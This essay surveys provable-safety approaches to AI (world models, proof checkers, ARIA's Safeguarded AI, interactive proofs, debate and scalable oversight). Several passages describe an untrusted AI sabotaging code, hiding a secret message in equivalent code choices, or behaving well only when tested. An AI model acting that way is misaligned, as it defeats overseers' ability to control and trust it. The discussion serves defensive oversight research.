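Suppose an AI model controls the gates of a reservoir that overflows at level 100. In the world model, water flows in at no more than 30 units an hour, fully open gates release 40 units an hour, and each unit changes the level by 1. The specification is that the level never reaches 100. The operators install a simple guard that reads the level every hour and, if it is above 60, opens the gates fully for the next hour. Otherwise, the AI can set the gates to any position.

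The proof has two cases. If an hour starts with the level at 60 or below, it can rise by at most 30, to no more than 90. If the hour starts above 60, the gates are fully open and the level falls by at least 10. So a level that starts at 90 or below never goes above 90. This holds for every pattern of rain within the limit and every decision the AI could make, so the operators don't have to understand the AI. But if a storm brings 50 units an hour, the reservoir can overflow even though the proof is valid.

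This world model only sets a limit on the rain instead of predicting it, which makes the model easier to get right. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people in the same way, by listing everything people might do and requiring the specification to hold in every case. They also want a monitor, such as a river gauge, to detect signs that the world model is wrong, and a backup system that can take over safely.

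The verifier can give a weaker guarantee than a proof that harm is impossible, such as a proof that the probability of harm is below some limit. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on eleven levels, from no quantitative guarantee to a proof short enough for a person to read, and count only the top three as strong.

They also give a formula for an imperfect world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a plan that is provably safe under the model is safe in reality with probability at least

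(1 − ε)^n.

For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9 percent if ε is one in a million, but only 37 percent if ε is one in a thousand. The proof cannot supply ε. Somebody has to estimate it from measurements and experience, so the final figure depends on that estimate even if the verifier is perfect.

### Why a weak checker could be enough

The strongest argument for the proposal is that a checker can be far less capable than the system whose work it checks. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the system's work to finding a needle in a haystack, and the checker's to confirming that it is a needle, which is much easier. They point out that a proof checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code, so people need to understand only those lines, not the proof. Omohundro, replying to a critic in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, describes an untrusted AI that submits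 designs or actions with proofs, which trusted systems can check with little computation before using the designs or actions.

A sound checker rejects invalid proofs no matter how capable the AI that wrote them, so people could rely on an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, without understanding it. Bugs like those found in Lean in 2026 weaken this argument, though people can fix them and run several checkers.

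Testing does not offer the protection of a proof that covers all inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues note that evaluators examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI might also behave well only when it detects a test, whereas such a proof would cover its behavior outside tests too.

Proofs could also help parties that distrust each other, since each can run its own checker. Writing a good specification takes a lot of work, but developers could reuse it for later AI systems, whereas they have to repeat thorough testing for each one.

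### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson gives the most detailed criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). His main objection is that proofs are about mathematical objects, while the threats people worry about are physical. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the landing software for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely or that a transistor wouldn't fail. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, so by these figures perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 percent.

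*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, answers Dickson and others. The co-author accepts that no model matches the world exactly, but argues that a model can be accurate without being precise. For example, a claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. The reservoir model can be accurate in the same way.

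The two sides disagree most clearly about biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI system could verify that a DNA sequence's risk of harmful use is below a stated level. Dickson argues that predicting how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

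The co-author replies that nobody needs such a simulation to rule out infection. A check could compare every protein that the virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and block the sequence if any pair might let the virus in. The check would be sound but incomplete, because it would also block some useful gene therapies. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that biological guarantees of this kind are "wildly past the state of the art", and the co-author concedes that current methods cannot deliver them. The check would also miss threats that don't infect human cells, such as a toxin or a virus that destroys wheat.

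Another commenter thinks Dickson attacked a stronger claim than the proposal needs, since one of its examples is a machine that cannot make certain known pathogens. Checking an order against a list of known pathogens is much easier than predicting harm, but the list would not include a new pathogen.

A world model must be cautious enough to be true and precise enough to be useful. A reservoir model that allowed any amount of rain would be true in every storm, but nobody could use it to prove that the reservoir was safe. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that models can meet both requirements in the cases that matter.

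Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI capable of carrying out a complicated and dangerous plan can exist, good enough world models must be possible too, because the AI would have to predict the world well. But people might still be unable to write such a model down, because the AI's knowledge may be spread through a neural network that nobody can read. A guarantee also has to cover every plan, while the AI needs only one that works.

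### Harm, neural networks and hardware

Even a perfect world model would not settle what counts as harm. Dickson's example is misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people in the wrong context. The co-author agrees that the approach does not suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It should work better for electricity grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well.

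This is a large concession, because the reply also says the approach is meant for AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would write a specification that forbids this. The best available response is to restrict how much the AI can communicate. Suppose a program has 1,000 places where the code could be written in either of two equivalent ways. The AI could hide a 1,000-bit message in those choices, more than enough for a secret key, and the program would still meet its specification. If the AI also has to prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can choose only whether to give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. However, few practical tasks have only one correct answer. The co-author suggests limiting the number of acceptable answers instead, which would still leave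 room for a short message.

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that attempts to specify correct behaviour face theoretical limits. One result is that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. But a yes answer to an NP-complete problem always has evidence that is quick to check, so this result is a bigger obstacle for the system searching for a proof than for the checker.

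Large neural networks are also hard to prove anything about, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. Proponents can get around this by proving something about the network's output or about a guard, as with the reservoir, or by replacing the network with ordinary code. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted a Python program from it, and the team then proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds any two numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and extracting the program behind a language model's answers would be much harder.

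Dickson's last objection is that a buyer cannot tell whether the machine on their desk matches the one described in the proof. It could have a faulty chip or a hidden backdoor, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all. The co-author proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which would have to be better protected than the Nikon camera that signed a fake picture of a pug flying an airliner.

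Events since 2024 have resolved part of the dispute. Dickson expected AI to help prove theorems, but not to help much with modelling and specification until it was superhuman. Omohundro replied that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. AI has gone well beyond that level, but there is much less evidence that it can write trustworthy models of physical and social systems.

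### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The main practical test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. Its three original strands were mathematical tools, AI models trained to use them, and applications in physical systems such as energy grids. Its organisers hoped to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its output.

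ARIA cancelled the AI strand in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon learn the necessary skills without a special team. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the strand into the tools.

The strand on physical systems also shrank. ARIA let its first projects finish but dropped the planned second phase and made cybersecurity the priority. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the original plan had wrongly assumed that dangerous AI might not become openly available. In the programme's new thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann, who took over as director that year, adds that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, which was another reason for the change. Ammann also describes the earlier changes in *Safeguarded AI*.

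The programme now aims to build open-source tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs at once. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, the specifications and assumptions will become the main thing people have to trust. Part of the work therefore aims to help people audit them, for example by showing a surprising case that a specification allows. In May the programme was also seeking teams to build and verify security-critical software, and others to attack the results. ARIA later opened a continuing call for projects, with quarterly reviews.

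The published results on physical systems are still early. One team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and identified promising uses. This is useful groundwork, but it does not test whether a guarantee holds once an AI system is running a real supply chain. ARIA changed course because of the pace of AI progress and the political outlook, not because an experiment had failed. The changes are therefore little evidence about whether Dickson is right, and the most ambitious part of the proposal remains largely untested.

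The narrower aim of securing software has better support. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that used verified components, including the seL4 kernel, in real systems such as a helicopter that carries people. These components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. The work took much human effort, which AI could now reduce. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration is a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose equipment increasingly communicates over the internet.

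Even critics tend to support using AI to write verified software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly does, but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety. Omohundro expects verified infrastructure to limit the damage a hostile AI could do. Another participant in that discussion replied that such an AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere, so the protection would be partial at best.

### A proof about hospital records

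Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to rewrite the code that decides who can open which patient's record. Under the hospital's policy, staff may read the records of patients in their care, and a doctor may open any record in an emergency after entering a reason. An engineer writes this policy in Lean as a rule called `Permitted`. The AI then submits its code with a proof of the following theorem:

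```
theorem no_unauthorised_read (history : List Event) :
    ∀ r ∈ reads history, Permitted history r
```

Here `history` is any sequence of logins, staff changes and requests. The function `reads` runs the new code on that history and lists every record the code hands over, who receives it and when. The theorem is that the policy permits all these reads.

Code that refuses every request would also satisfy the theorem, and it would lock doctors out in an emergency. The hospital therefore needs a second theorem, which states that the code grants every request the policy permits. If the checker accepts both proofs, the overseer knows that:

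- the code never gives a record to someone whom the policy excludes, as long as the model describes the system correctly;
- the code never refuses someone whom the policy allows;
- both statements hold even if the AI that wrote the code was trying to sabotage the hospital.

The overseer still does not know:

- **whether the policy is right.** If the list of care teams is updated only at midnight, a nurse who changes wards at 8 a.m. can read former patients' records for another 16 hours. A receptionist who can edit the list can add themselves to any team.
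- **whether information leaks by another route.** Someone might copy a backup or photograph a screen. If the system answers "access denied" for real patients and "no such record" for everyone else, an employee can find out whether a neighbour is a patient without opening any record.
- **why the AI wrote the code as it did.** Many different programs satisfy both theorems. The AI may have chosen one because it was fast, or because it contained a hidden message.

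The hospital can close some of these gaps by adding theorems. For example, it could require a proof that the system gives people without access the same answer whether or not a record exists. To rule out leaks through response times, the formal model would also have to include how long each answer takes. Someone has to think of each leak before adding a theorem to rule it out.

Effects on other systems are harder to specify. A commenter in the discussion of Dickson's essay distinguishes proving that a program is secure from proving that it is no threat to anything else. A proof can show that a program never writes outside its own memory. But proving that its ordinary requests never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server would require a model of that server and of every other system the program might contact.

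### Questioning a more powerful prover

Some true statements have no known proof short enough to check directly. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a checker with limited computing power asks a much more powerful prover random questions. An honest prover can answer them all, but the checker is very likely to catch a prover defending a false claim.

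A method called the sum-check protocol, from around 1990, shows how this works. The prover claims to know the total of a formula over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 values to add, far too many for the checker. A formula with two variables is enough to show the idea:

g(x, y) = x + 2xy + 3y.

Its four values are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the true total is 10. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that it is 12.

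The prover must first send the checker a formula in x alone that gives the sum over both values of y. The correct formula is g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 4x + 3, which equals 3 at x = 0 and 7 at x = 1, for a total of 10. To defend 12, the prover has to send a different formula, such as 4x + 4, which equals 4 and 8. The checker then picks a random number, say x = 57, and the prover must justify the value 4 × 57 + 4 = 232. The correct value is 231, so the prover has to defend another false total, with only y left to sum over. After one more round, the checker has a number for each variable and can calculate g itself.

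The prover can escape detection only if its false formula agrees with the correct one at the random number. Each formula is a straight line, and two different lines cross at most once. With 100 variables, the checker needs 100 rounds. If it does its arithmetic modulo the prime 2^61 − 1 and picks its random numbers from the possible remainders, the probability that it accepts a false claim is below one in 10^16.

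Adi Shamir used this method to prove that every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory has an interactive proof, even if solving it takes an astronomical amount of time. The checker has to keep its random choices secret until the prover has committed to an answer, since a prover that knew them in advance could prepare a false answer that would pass the check. The method also needs an exact mathematical claim, so it cannot establish that a hospital's policy is fair. An honest prover also has to be able to do the calculation, which may be beyond any real AI.

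### Models that prove their own answers

A model that is right 99 percent of the time can still be wrong on any particular answer. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues propose training a model to prove to a checker that each of its answers is correct. They tested this on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

For 84 and 30, the answer is 6. The model also supplies the numbers −1 and 3, and the checker confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30 and that

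(−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6.

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left-hand side, so it must divide 6 and cannot be larger than 6. A model that answered 3 could not pass the check, because no whole-number multiples of 84 and 30 add up to 3.

The researchers trained a small model on examples of proofs that the checker had accepted. It then proved about 60 percent of its answers, rising to about 96 percent when the training examples included the intermediate steps. Training affects only completeness, because the checker rejects every wrong answer however the model was trained. The method assumes that a sound checker already exists for the task, and usually a supply of accepted proofs to learn from. Most questions people ask AI models have neither, unlike greatest common divisors, which have had both for centuries.

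### Debate

Debate is meant for questions without such a checker. In the version Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes, so the judge may not have to find them alone.

Debate works best on an exact calculation. Suppose a calculation has a million steps, each combining two bits into one. One debater writes down the result of every step, and the other names a step it says is wrong. The judge needs 20 bits to identify that step and three more to check it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) generalises this result. The number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the calculation's size, so making the calculation a thousand times longer adds about ten bits.

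Arguments in ordinary language are harder to judge. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into hundreds of plausible steps, and an honest opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong without being able to find the faulty step. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate to address this problem. One debater divides the claim into smaller claims, the other estimates how likely each is to be true, and the first challenges an estimate. They proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. The proof assumes that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the estimates. This assumption may not hold for a long chain of reasoning.

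Experiments have given mixed results. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. A small strict check also marked, for the judges, quotations that really appeared in the story. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often weaker AI systems could successfully oversee one 400 Elo points stronger, a gap at which the better chess player is expected to score 91 percent. The estimates were about 52 percent for debate and between 9 and 14 percent for three other tasks, including finding backdoors in code. Even with debate, oversight would fail almost half the time, which would be unacceptable where one mistake could be disastrous.

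A 2025 study from the UK AI Security Institute by Marie Buhl and colleagues sets out what developers would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI that does research honest. They would have to show that the AI has become good at debating, that doing well in debates means it is mostly honest, that it will stay honest after deployment, and that its job tolerates some errors. A formal proof needs none of these assumptions, but it requires a precise statement of what the AI is supposed to achieve.

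### How much work has a strict check?

Nobody seems to have a good estimate of what fraction of economically valuable work could be formally verified, but in recent tests of AI on office work, many tasks still need a human grader.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own work in October 2026. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, and graders applied the same standards they use for human staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. They point out that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, which is one reason high scores can exaggerate a model's usefulness.

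A second test in November covered six models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. Human graders gave Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models also preferred their own output to better work by humans, so replacing the human graders with AI would not have been safe.

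Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Jason Wei's verifier's law predicts such a gap. If the law is right, AI will tend to improve fastest on work that is easiest to oversee with strict checks. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad range of defences against AI's risks, and think the most neglected is making society more resilient.

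Epoch's tests cover one research organisation and measure how well models did the work, not how much of it could be strictly checked. Many of the tasks probably include parts that a program could check. For example, a program can confirm that the budget in a research plan adds up and that the code runs, but Epoch's staff still have to decide whether the research question is worth asking.
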